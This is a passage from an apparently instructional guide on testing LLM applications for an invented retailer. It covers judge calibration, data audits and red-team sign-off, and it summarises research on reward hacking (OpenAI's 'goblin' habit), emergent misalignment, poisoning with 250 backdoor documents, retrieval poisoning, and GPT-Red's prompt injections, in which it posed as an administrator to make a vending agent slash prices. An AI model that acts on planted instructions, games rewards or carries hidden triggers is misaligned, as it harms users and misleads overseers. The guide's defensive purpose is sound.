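Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula, a method that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

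t = (p + b − 1) / (g + b − 1)

For the reported 87.5%, this gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 90%. To estimate g and b, people have to grade a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. With 1,000 test cases, if people grade 200 randomly chosen replies, about 180 good and 20 bad, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 5 points.

That is disappointing, because the same 200 human grades would give a margin of about 4 points without any judge. Lee and colleagues found the same when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the judges gave a more precise result than human grading alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set of questions.

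The judge becomes worthwhile if the retailer can reuse the 200 grades for many releases, but this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the concise candidate's bad answers read smoothly but omit an exception, so the judge catches only 60% of them instead of 80%. If 86% of the candidate's answers are good, the judge would rate 87.3% as good, almost the same as the baseline's 87.5%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 89.7%, which hides nearly all of the four-point decline.

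Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. A method that used human grades for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

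The retailer should therefore have people grade some of each candidate's replies. A random sample will contain few bad replies, so staff can also take good ones, delete an exception from each and check whether the judge detects the omission. The human grades need checking too because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, if graders make mistakes, g and b measure agreement with those graders rather than correctness.

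### When the judge changes

Suppose the retailer switches to a stricter judge that still passes 95% of good answers but now fails 95% of bad ones. The score of an unchanged assistant with 90% good answers drops from 87.5% to 86%. The new judge is better, but a gate that compares the new score with the stored one would wrongly register a decline in quality. Having the new judge regrade the baseline's saved replies before any comparison solves this.

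A newer version of a judge model isn't always better or stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals with the same prompts. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma may have become slightly stricter, though the evidence was weak. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. Mistral still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a person who read only the comments might not have noticed that most of the scores were identical. The same update didn't cause this problem when the model scored code reviews.

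Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. If the scores have bunched together, the team should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the examples by score has changed, the team should regrade the old results. If all the scores have merely shifted, an adjustment is enough.

A provider may also update a judge without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of replies that people have already graded. Changes to the assistant can't affect those old replies, so a change in their grades must come from the judge. In trials with a real change of judge model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120. The statistics have to allow for repeated checking, because an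 ordinary significance test, repeated after every new grade, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

The retailer's manifest for version 43 records the test scores but not what produced them. It needs a few more lines, invented here:

```
judge:        provider's version of 2026-10-02, temperature 0
rubric:       support rubric, version 6
calibration:  set 3, 200 replies, two human graders, 2026-11-10
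error rates:  passes 95% of good replies, fails 80% of bad ones
```

If the judge or the rubric changes, the retailer has to measure the error rates again and regrade the baseline. A one-word edit to the rubric therefore needs the same review as one to the system prompt.

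## How are changes to training and retrieval data checked?

The manifest for the invented retailer's version 43 lists fine-tuning data set 5 and a snapshot of the retrieval corpus. These entries help only if the retailer has kept both exactly as they were. So the team freezes each version, and any corrections go into the next one. A fingerprint of the whole file, which engineers usually call a content hash, shows whether anyone has changed it since. The record for the next data set, also invented, might look like this:

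```
data set:     6, frozen 2026-12-03, fingerprint c47a90
candidates:   6,310 examples
removed:      40 bad format, 870 duplicates,
              310 personal data, 90 matched test cases
kept:         5,000
sources:      3,900 chats rated highly by staff,
              900 written by staff, 200 bought from a supplier
licence:      supplier's contract permits commercial training
filters:      format 3, duplicates 2, personal data 5, overlap 4
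```

Each example should also have its own fingerprint and a note of where it came from, known as its lineage. The team can compare fingerprints to see which examples are new since data set 5. If a customer asks the retailer to delete her chats, or the supplier turns out to have copied its examples from someone else, the team can use lineage to find the affected examples and every model trained on them. Deleting the examples doesn't undo their effect on a model already trained on them, so the retailer may have to retrain it.

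Licences can limit which data a company uses. *LLM Readiness Harness* ran its benchmarks on public collections of support tickets but generates artificial tickets for products, to avoid licences that forbid commercial use.

### When a data change takes effect

Fine-tuning data affects an application only after a model is trained on it. Training produces a new model version, which can go through the release gate like any other change. But training can alter any answer, including answers on subjects the data doesn't cover, and no one can remove a single example's effect from the trained model.

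A document in the retrieval corpus can change answers as soon as the application adds it to the searchable copy (the index). It affects only the conversations in which the search returns it, and staff can remove it in minutes. However, uploads such as the legal department's revised returns policy can bypass the gate. The retailer can prevent this by building a second index, testing the assistant on it and only then switching over. The snapshot should also include the search settings, since cutting the same documents into shorter passages can change what the search returns.

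### Checks before training or indexing

Teams start with the check that takes the least work, using a program to confirm that every training example has a customer message and a reply, that neither is empty, and that the file has the right structure. In retrieval documents, errors usually come from converting files to text. For example, a returns policy may look fine as a PDF but lose a footnote about opened cosmetics when software extracts its text, so someone should read the extracted version.

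The next check is for duplicates. An example that appears 30 times has far more influence on training than one that appears once. In a retrieval corpus, five near-copies of the returns policy can fill all five places in the search results and push out the warranty terms. Fingerprints find exact copies, but finding near-copies requires a similarity measure and a threshold, which may be too lax. The repetitive template-made tickets in *LLM Readiness Harness* had a duplicate rate of zero. They also got a perfect quality score, which measured only how closely the mix of tickets matched the planned quotas.

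Datasets are checked for personal data because a fine-tuned model may repeat it to another customer and a retrieval system can display it. Simple patterns find card numbers and email addresses, but finding names and medical details usually takes a language model or a person. If a filter masks every order number as "[ORDER]", a model trained on that data may learn to write "[ORDER]" to customers.

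The team then compares the training examples with the test cases. If a chat appears in both, the model can pass the test by remembering the reply. Suppose the retailer had missed an overlap of 90 chats among its 1,000 test cases. A model that handles 90% of new conversations correctly but passes all 90 of these would score 90.9%, which could hide a decline of almost a point. *LLM Readiness Harness* separates its test data from its training data before any experiment and takes its frozen regression cases from the test data. Reworded copies of a chat can still end up in both sets, so the retailer should also search for close matches.

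Finally, a program compares the new data with the old by topic, language, length and vocabulary. If refund chats rise from 5% of the examples to 20%, the cause may be a product recall in October, and an assistant using the new data may offer refunds too readily. The comparison helps reviewers decide which examples to check first, but it can't establish whether the shift is a fault.

### How much an audit can find

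Suppose a colleague reads 50 of the 5,000 examples, chosen at random. If 2% of the examples state the wrong refund rule, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If only ten examples contain the fault, each has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

| Examples with the fault | Chance of seeing one in 50 | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
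|---|---|---|
| 100 of 5,000 | 64% | about 150 |
| 10 of 5,000 | 9.6% | about 1,300 |

Reading 1,300 examples at two minutes each takes 43 hours. The reader also has to recognise the fault. Someone who notices a wrong refund rule 70% of the time has only about a 50% chance of finding it in 50 examples if it appears in 2% of the batch. If all 50 examples are clean, as many as 6% of the batch could still be faulty.

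Reading the examples most likely to be faulty works much better. Suppose all ten faulty examples came from the new supplier, which provided 200. Reading 50 of those 200 gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty example, in the same 100 minutes. This requires a record of where each example came from. It therefore makes sense to divide audit time between a random sample and the parts of the data that are new, unusual or from an untested source.

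### Finding the right document and following it

After the data checks, the team tests the trained model or the rebuilt index with its usual harness. For retrieval, an overall score isn't enough, because a wrong answer can come from the search or the model.

Suppose the search returns the right document for 80 of 100 warranty questions, and the assistant answers correctly from it in 76 of those 80. A better prompt could fix at most four of the 24 wrong answers, while a better search could fix up to 20. Someone who sees only the total of 76% can't tell this, and may rewrite the prompt instead of improving the search.

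*LLM Readiness Harness* scores retrieval and answering separately. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the search retrieves a relevant document, and faithfulness measures how far the retrieved text supports the answer. On a set of finance questions with five documents retrieved, the hit rate was about 57%. Faithfulness was 0.78 for GPT-4.1-mini but only 0.39 for the newer GPT-5.2. Both models used the same search, so improving it would not have addressed the difference. GPT-5.2 may have added more information from its training, or the automatic grader may have scored its style of answer inaccurately.

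Raising the number of documents from three to ten increased the hit rate from 53% to 64% but more than doubled the cost. In a smaller trial on scientific claims, re-sorting the search results lowered the hit rate from 85% to 81% but raised faithfulness from 0.48 to 0.53. The trial used 80 questions, so the fall in the hit rate represents only three questions, and the trial can't show which setting is better.

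An answer can be faithful to the retrieved documents and still be wrong. If last year's returns policy is still in the corpus, the assistant may accurately quote its 14-day limit to a customer who now has 30 days. That answer would pass a faithfulness check, and only a test case with the current answer, or an expiry date on the old document, would catch the mistake.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

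OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread through several models before the company found its source. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

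Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Its system prompt included instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response almost 80 times that of other responses.

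The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained its models for the Nerdy personality with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. This effect was unintended, as it was in 2025 when a reward based on user feedback made GPT-4o flatter people.

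OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The company thinks the problem then grew because some outputs that mentioned goblins were reused as fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned an animal would have removed good data.

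The evidence that the reward encouraged the habit is strong, since OpenAI could compare outputs for the same task and watch the habit grow during training. There is weaker evidence that reusing outputs as training data reinforced it. The fine-tuning data contained goblins, so this loop was possible, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a model trained without those examples to measure their effect.

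OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to limit these mentions.

The habit lasted so long because no evaluation score fell. An answer about databases that mentions a "little goblin" can still be correct, safe and well formatted, so it passes every test that checks those things. The reward score could only have risen, because answers that mentioned goblins scored higher. The habit was also too rare to appear in most test sets. Suppose one in 10,000 of the invented retailer's replies mentioned a goblin and a new model raised this by 175%. A test of 1,000 cases would probably contain no goblins before or after the change, but the daily count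 would rise from about 10 to 27. A program that compares word counts between versions could easily flag that rise.

### Why a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested this sort of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned two small models on four habits, including mentioning goblins and agreeing with users' wrong answers. For each model and habit, they trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, then tested the 120 copies under the other prompts.

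The goblin habit spread widely when models learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but it mostly stayed confined to the training prompt when they learned it under some other prompts. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Prompts that moved it further tended to confine the habit more, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. The researchers think that every prompt draws on a shared default character, and that training under an ordinary prompt changes that character.

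This fits OpenAI's account only partly. When the researchers trained a model to mention goblins under a playful prompt, it did so 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others, so most of the habit did not spread. OpenAI's models were far larger, learned from rewards instead of examples and went through several rounds of training, any of which could explain the difference. The retailer's fine-tuning examples would probably use a plain support prompt, which if anything makes the risk of spread higher. The retailer should therefore test the new model with other prompts too, particularly if a second application uses the same model.

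In the same study, a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests accepted all of those in the test. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26%, whereas the original model had accepted none. A prompt instruction can therefore hide much of a trained habit without removing it. Changing the training worked better. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the model's original character, cheating on coding tests fell from between 42 and 55% to at most 0.2%, with no loss of the accuracy gained in training. A company that rents fine-tuning from a provider may not be able to add such a penalty.

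### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause harmful behavior in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

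In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. So the effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, and a filter that checks only the replies would treat requested and unrequested insecure code alike. Training models to comply with harmful requests did not produce the effect either, so a test of whether the model still refuses such requests could miss it.

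Asking for answers in a code-like format also increased the bad answers, and some models that had seemed unaffected began to give them. The retailer should therefore ask some of its test questions in the same format as its training examples. Stopping the training early did not solve the problem, because the bad answers appeared while the model was still learning the task.

These results may overstate the risk for a company that fine-tunes on its own support chats. The 20% figure comes from a few questions chosen to reveal the problem, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that reported rates depend strongly on the questions. The training data was also uniformly bad. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A competent programmer reading 50 examples would have noticed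 the insecure code at once, but probably would not have predicted its effect on answers about boredom. Most of these experiments used artificial data, and it is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes have the same effect.

The effect also occurs in larger open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity toward honesty while it answered lowered the rate only to 21–24%. Preventing the effect during training may work better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of activity that exists before fine-tuning, and blocking that pattern throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. The two experiments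 used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The same pattern of activity may help with screening. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that measures how far each training example moves a model's activity toward an unwanted trait, which can flag examples that ordinary content filters pass. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But these methods need access to the model's internals, and researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) puts some of the disagreement down to inconsistent tests. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each fine-tuned model with both the original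 and a second model trained on matched harmless data. The retailer can similarly compare models trained on data sets 5 and 6. If both show the same change, the new examples in data set 6 aren't the cause.

### Traits passed through unrelated outputs

Reviewers can't always tell by reading training data how it will affect a model. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from outputs that never mention them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output containing anything else. They then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the lists. In some settings, the student named the teacher's animal far more often after training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal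 Learning* (2026) found that related preferences can also increase in the student, along with the teacher's own.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in 13% when tested without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

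The word "artifact" makes the effect sound less relevant to companies than it is. The effect was strongest with LoRA, which is popular because it needs little compute, and with the same system prompt in training and in service, which the retailer would naturally use. But the retailer's data consists mostly of real chats, and a fondness for wolves would do it little harm. The finding matters more if the company trains on replies written by another model, because reading them isn't a reliable way to find out what else that model passes on.

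A model judge used as a reward may have a similar influence. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score a student model's made-up words or numbers. Although the student saw no text from the judge, its preference shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups, usually by too little to change the animal it named. The models were very small, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. They also found that judges that preferred rude or harsh answers could pass on that preference.

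### Planted training examples and documents

Someone may also plant bad data on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with a few planted documents in each training set. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

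For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Someone reading randomly chosen passages of that length would have to read almost two million for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the trained model is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model behaves normally unless a test contains the phrase. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour in some experiments. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the result doesn't show that anyone could attack a commercial model this way.

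Filtering the training data may not be enough to remove a preference that someone has planted in it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that inspected or rewrote the data, and none reliably removed the preference. Audits of the trained model sometimes detected it.

A retrieval corpus is easier to tamper with than training data, because a single document can affect answers without any training. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested defences on 100 questions from each of two public question sets. They ran every question with clean documents and with planted ones, both with and without the defence. One defence, TrustRAG, filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between the rest. On the harder set, with one planted passage per question, the planted answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies whether or not TrustRAG was used,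 apparently because it prevented 20 bad answers and introduced 20 new ones.

Reading those 40 replies showed that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the false answer to question or reject it. A model judge that checked whether replies endorsed the false answer counted 35 bad answers without the defence and 11 with it. A company relying on exact text matching would have dropped a defence that worked.

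Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased endorsements of the planted answer from 35 to 61 in 100 on one set and from 42 to 55 in 100 on the other. A detector based on search scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, but none when all five were, probably because no genuine passage was left for comparison. The answering model was a small one from 2024, so current models may resist planted passages better, but the retailer should measure that before relying on a prompt instruction.

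Other defences work on the search step. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) reduced the success of planted documents across four search models and four kinds of attack, without changing the answering model. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), most defences target a single kind of attack and do less well when several are mixed. The retailer's strongest protection is probably control over who can add documents. If only named staff can publish to the index and customer reviews stay out of it, outsiders have few ways to plant a document.

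### What the data shows and what only the system shows

| Fault | Visible in the data? | Visible in the system's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken format, exact copies | yes, to a program | sometimes |
| Wrong refund rule in 2% of examples | usually, in a careful audit | in the refund slice, if the model learns it |
| Outdated policy in the corpus | yes, if documents have dates | yes, if test answers are current |
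| A verbal habit such as the goblins | yes, if someone counts words | in live traffic, rarely in a small test |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | the bad examples, but not their reach | yes, with questions outside the topic |
| A preference passed through numbers | no | yes, if someone asks about it under the training prompt |
| Behaviour tied to a secret phrase | rarely | only if a test contains the phrase |

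A data change therefore needs some tests unrelated to the data. For data set 6, the retailer could ask both the old and the new model 200 extra questions about health, money, relationships and other subjects its assistant rarely gets asked about. It could also compare word counts in a few thousand replies from each model. Neither check would find a secret phrase. To guard against one, the retailer has to rely mostly on knowing who supplied the data, and it can turn down the 200 bought examples if the supplier can't say where they came from.

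## What does red-team sign-off involve, and what does a pass mean?

The invented retailer's test cases mostly represent customers who want a correct answer. Some customers will reword a request many times to get something else. Before release, a red team imitates these customers, and whoever signs off the change has to judge what the team found.

Suppose the retailer wants its assistant to issue refunds of up to $100 on its own. Until now, a member of staff has approved each refund the assistant prepared. Without that approval, a customer who talks the assistant into wrongly promising a refund also gets the money.

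### From possible attackers to a decision

The red team starts by writing down what it is testing and who might attack it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses. Applied to the refund change, it might look like this:

| Part of the scheme | Refund change |
|---|---|
| System | the assistant, the payment code, the order database and every text the assistant reads |
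| Actor | a dishonest customer, an outsider who can post product reviews, an honest customer who makes a mistake |
| Techniques | false claims, persistence, instructions planted in text the assistant reads |
| Weakness | the model can't reliably tell an instruction from information |
| Impact | wrong refunds, leaked orders |

Honest customers belong in the table because a system can fail without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident.

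They also advise starting with the impact and working backwards. The retailer would ask how money could wrongly leave the company, so its testers would examine the payment code as well as the chat. In one of Microsoft's operations, the team found that a video application used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach internal resources. Testing only the model would have missed this flaw.

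The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that whoever plans the attacks be independent of the manager responsible for the product. It also advises involving experts in the relevant field. For refunds, that could be someone from the fraud department, who knows what dishonest customers already try on human staff. The testers work on a copy of the payment system and log every attempt, including failed ones. They agree beforehand whom to call if they find a serious flaw in the live version.

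Next, the team grades its findings. Microsoft grades prompt injections, in which text from someone without authority gets a model to follow its instructions, by the damage they allow. A flaw is critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, while the user does nothing. If the user has to do something first, such as click a link, the grade is "important", one step lower. The retailer's findings, all invented, might be these:

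| Finding | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gets store credit for somebody else's order | critical | the payment code checks who placed the order |
| Text planted in a review makes the assistant refund shoppers who ask about that product | important | the assistant no longer reads reviews |
| A dropped connection gives an honest customer two refunds | not on Microsoft's scale | the payment code allows one refund per item |
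| A persistent customer gets a refund two days after the deadline | low | none, as the retailer accepts the cost |

Microsoft's scale doesn't cover the double refund because no attacker is involved, so the retailer has to grade the error by cost. If the retailer handles 5,000 refund conversations a day and one in 1,000 pays out an extra $60, it loses $300 a day. That loss will stay fairly steady, whereas the cost of an attack can jump overnight when somebody posts the attack on a forum.

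None of the fixes relies on telling the model to be more careful. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output, so the payment code has to stay secure even when a customer has completely fooled the assistant.

The testers then repeat the original attacks and look for ways around the fixes. This may take several rounds, because a fix can create a new problem. If the support manager also added "Be suspicious of refund claims" to the prompt, the attacks might fail, but honest customers might also lose refunds they were owed. The retailer therefore has to rerun its ordinary refund cases too. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, also includes estimating the risk that remains after the fixes.

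The decision depends on that remaining risk. The retailer can release the change if no serious finding is open, and it should block the change if a critical finding is open. If the open findings are serious but not critical, it can release the change with conditions that limit the damage.

### The sign-off record

An invented record for the refund change:

```
change:       assistant issues refunds up to $100 without staff
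release:      support assistant, version 47
tested:       full application, with a copy of the payment system
attackers:    dishonest customers, outsiders who post reviews,
              honest customers who make mistakes
not tested:   phone calls, photos of damaged goods, stolen accounts
testers:      two from the fraud department, one outside firm
effort:       12 working days, with access to the system prompt
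findings:     1 critical, 1 important, 1 double refund, 1 low
retest:       3 fixed; no way around the fixes in 3 working days
decision:     release with conditions, valid for 90 days
conditions:   staff approve refunds to accounts under 30 days old;
              refunds return to staff if the daily total doubles
signed:       finance director, 2027-01-18
overrule:     chief executive only, in writing, with reasons
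```

The "not tested" entry is easy to leave out and may be the most useful one later. If the retailer starts accepting photos of damaged goods as evidence, anyone reading the record can see that the approval doesn't cover photos.

The finance director signs because the losses would come out of her budget and she gains nothing from an early launch. The chief executive can overrule her in either direction, but should not be able to change the findings or their grades. An executive may decide that a critical flaw is worth the risk for a week, but relabelling it "low" would hide that decision from later readers of the record.

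The Japan AI Safety Institute says that changes that may call for a new round of red teaming after release include further training of the model, new security measures, shifts in the outside environment and changes to the system prompt. A new round for every prompt change would be unworkable for the retailer. It makes 30 prompt changes a quarter and each review takes 12 working days, so it would need 360 working days of review every quarter.

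A graded rule is more realistic. The retailer could require a full review for a new tool, a higher refund limit, a different model or a new source of text that outsiders can write. It might give a prompt edit about refunds one day of attack testing. For every other edit, it would automatically rerun the attacks that worked before, since even adding "be concise" could shorten an explanation that had kept the assistant from complying with an attack.

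### What Microsoft publishes about its reviews

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, some bare models and others complete applications. The red team only looks for risks, and the product teams fix them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that red teaming is different from benchmarking. A benchmark tests many models on the same questions, which makes them easy to compare, but it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team can look for harms that nobody has defined yet or that arise only in one product. For example, their team connected a model to speech software to test whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Once a red team has found a new kind of harm, others can build a benchmark for it.

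They also found that simple methods often worked at least as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. For example, one model that read both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image. A retailer without machine learning researchers can therefore still run a worthwhile red-team exercise.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company handled more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft requires a sensitive-use review when a system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. For the product and feature reviews, employees answer a few factual questions about their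 product, and a program assigns the requirements. Wrong answers could lead to requirements that are too light, and Microsoft has added quality checks on these assessments.

In its account of these reviews, Microsoft doesn't say how many products they blocked, delayed or changed. The published figures are counts of submitted cases, which show that the process is busy but not how strict it is. The red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Unless each covered many products, most of the 2,500 reviews must have relied on other evidence, such as the product team's own tests.

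### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A red-team report describes one version of a system, and the next prompt edit can bring back a flaw that the team had fixed. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a free program that turns red-team findings into automatic tests. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), the company's engineers did not want the lessons of red teaming to remain only in individual reports.

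An engineer writes a short test that describes the situation and connects it to the application. RAMPART supplies variations of the attack, carries on the conversation, and checks which tools the assistant used and what they changed. For the retailer's critical finding, the test would check whether a refund for somebody else's order appears in the copy of the payment system. The test returns a pass or a fail and can run on every change. So far, RAMPART's most mature tests cover instructions planted in documents, emails and other text that an assistant reads.

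An engineer can run each test many times and set a pass mark. Microsoft gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs, which would be far too lenient for refunds. If an attack worked one time in ten, the system would still pass a ten-run test under that rule 93% of the time, yet a customer who tried the attack 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting a refund at least once.

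The tests contain only weaknesses that someone has already found. Microsoft writes that an encoded finding is "permanently covered" and never silently regresses, but this holds at best for the original attack and its close variations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences of machine learning systems, calls resistance to existing attacks a bare minimum that in no way suggests resistance to further ones. Google's researchers write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that fixed attacks give a useful baseline, but that an attacker who knows the defence will design an attack to get past it.

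### GPT-Red, an automated attacker

OpenAI has tried to automate the search for new attacks. In July 2026, it announced GPT-Red, a model that it trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how the attacker and several defending models learned by competing. Most of the training concerned prompt injection, and each round went roughly as follows:

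1. The system picks a defender, an ordinary task such as searching the web, and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. It tries out attacks on the defender, sees the responses and submits its best one.
3. Automatic checks throw out attacks that a real outsider could not carry out.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and still finishing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing everything.
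5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of tricks. With several defenders, it had to find each one's weakness. Many attacks designed for one model failed when the researchers tried them on eight others. The full training run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main models.

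OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red teamers attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The ability to practise on the target may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could practise. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

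GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The retailer's refund assistant would hold similar powers, so its payment code should never accept a claim of authority made in a chat message.

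OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How well GPT-5.6 did depended heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks it failed to resist |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | none |
| GPT-Red's injections placed directly in the chat | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| Strong GPT-Red attacks, tasks and settings kept out of its training | from 11% to almost 50% |

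The table is good evidence that a model can score perfectly on old attacks and still have serious weaknesses. Someone who ran only the test with human attacks would conclude that GPT-5.6 was immune. The last row overstates the danger in everyday use, because the researchers chose particularly strong attacks and unfamiliar settings for it. Some of the failures also come from ambiguous cases or grading errors.

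OpenAI also reports that its latest models scored so high on the common robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement or reveal remaining weaknesses. Yet GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. A company deciding whether to approve a model may therefore learn very little from a 99% score on a public test of this kind.

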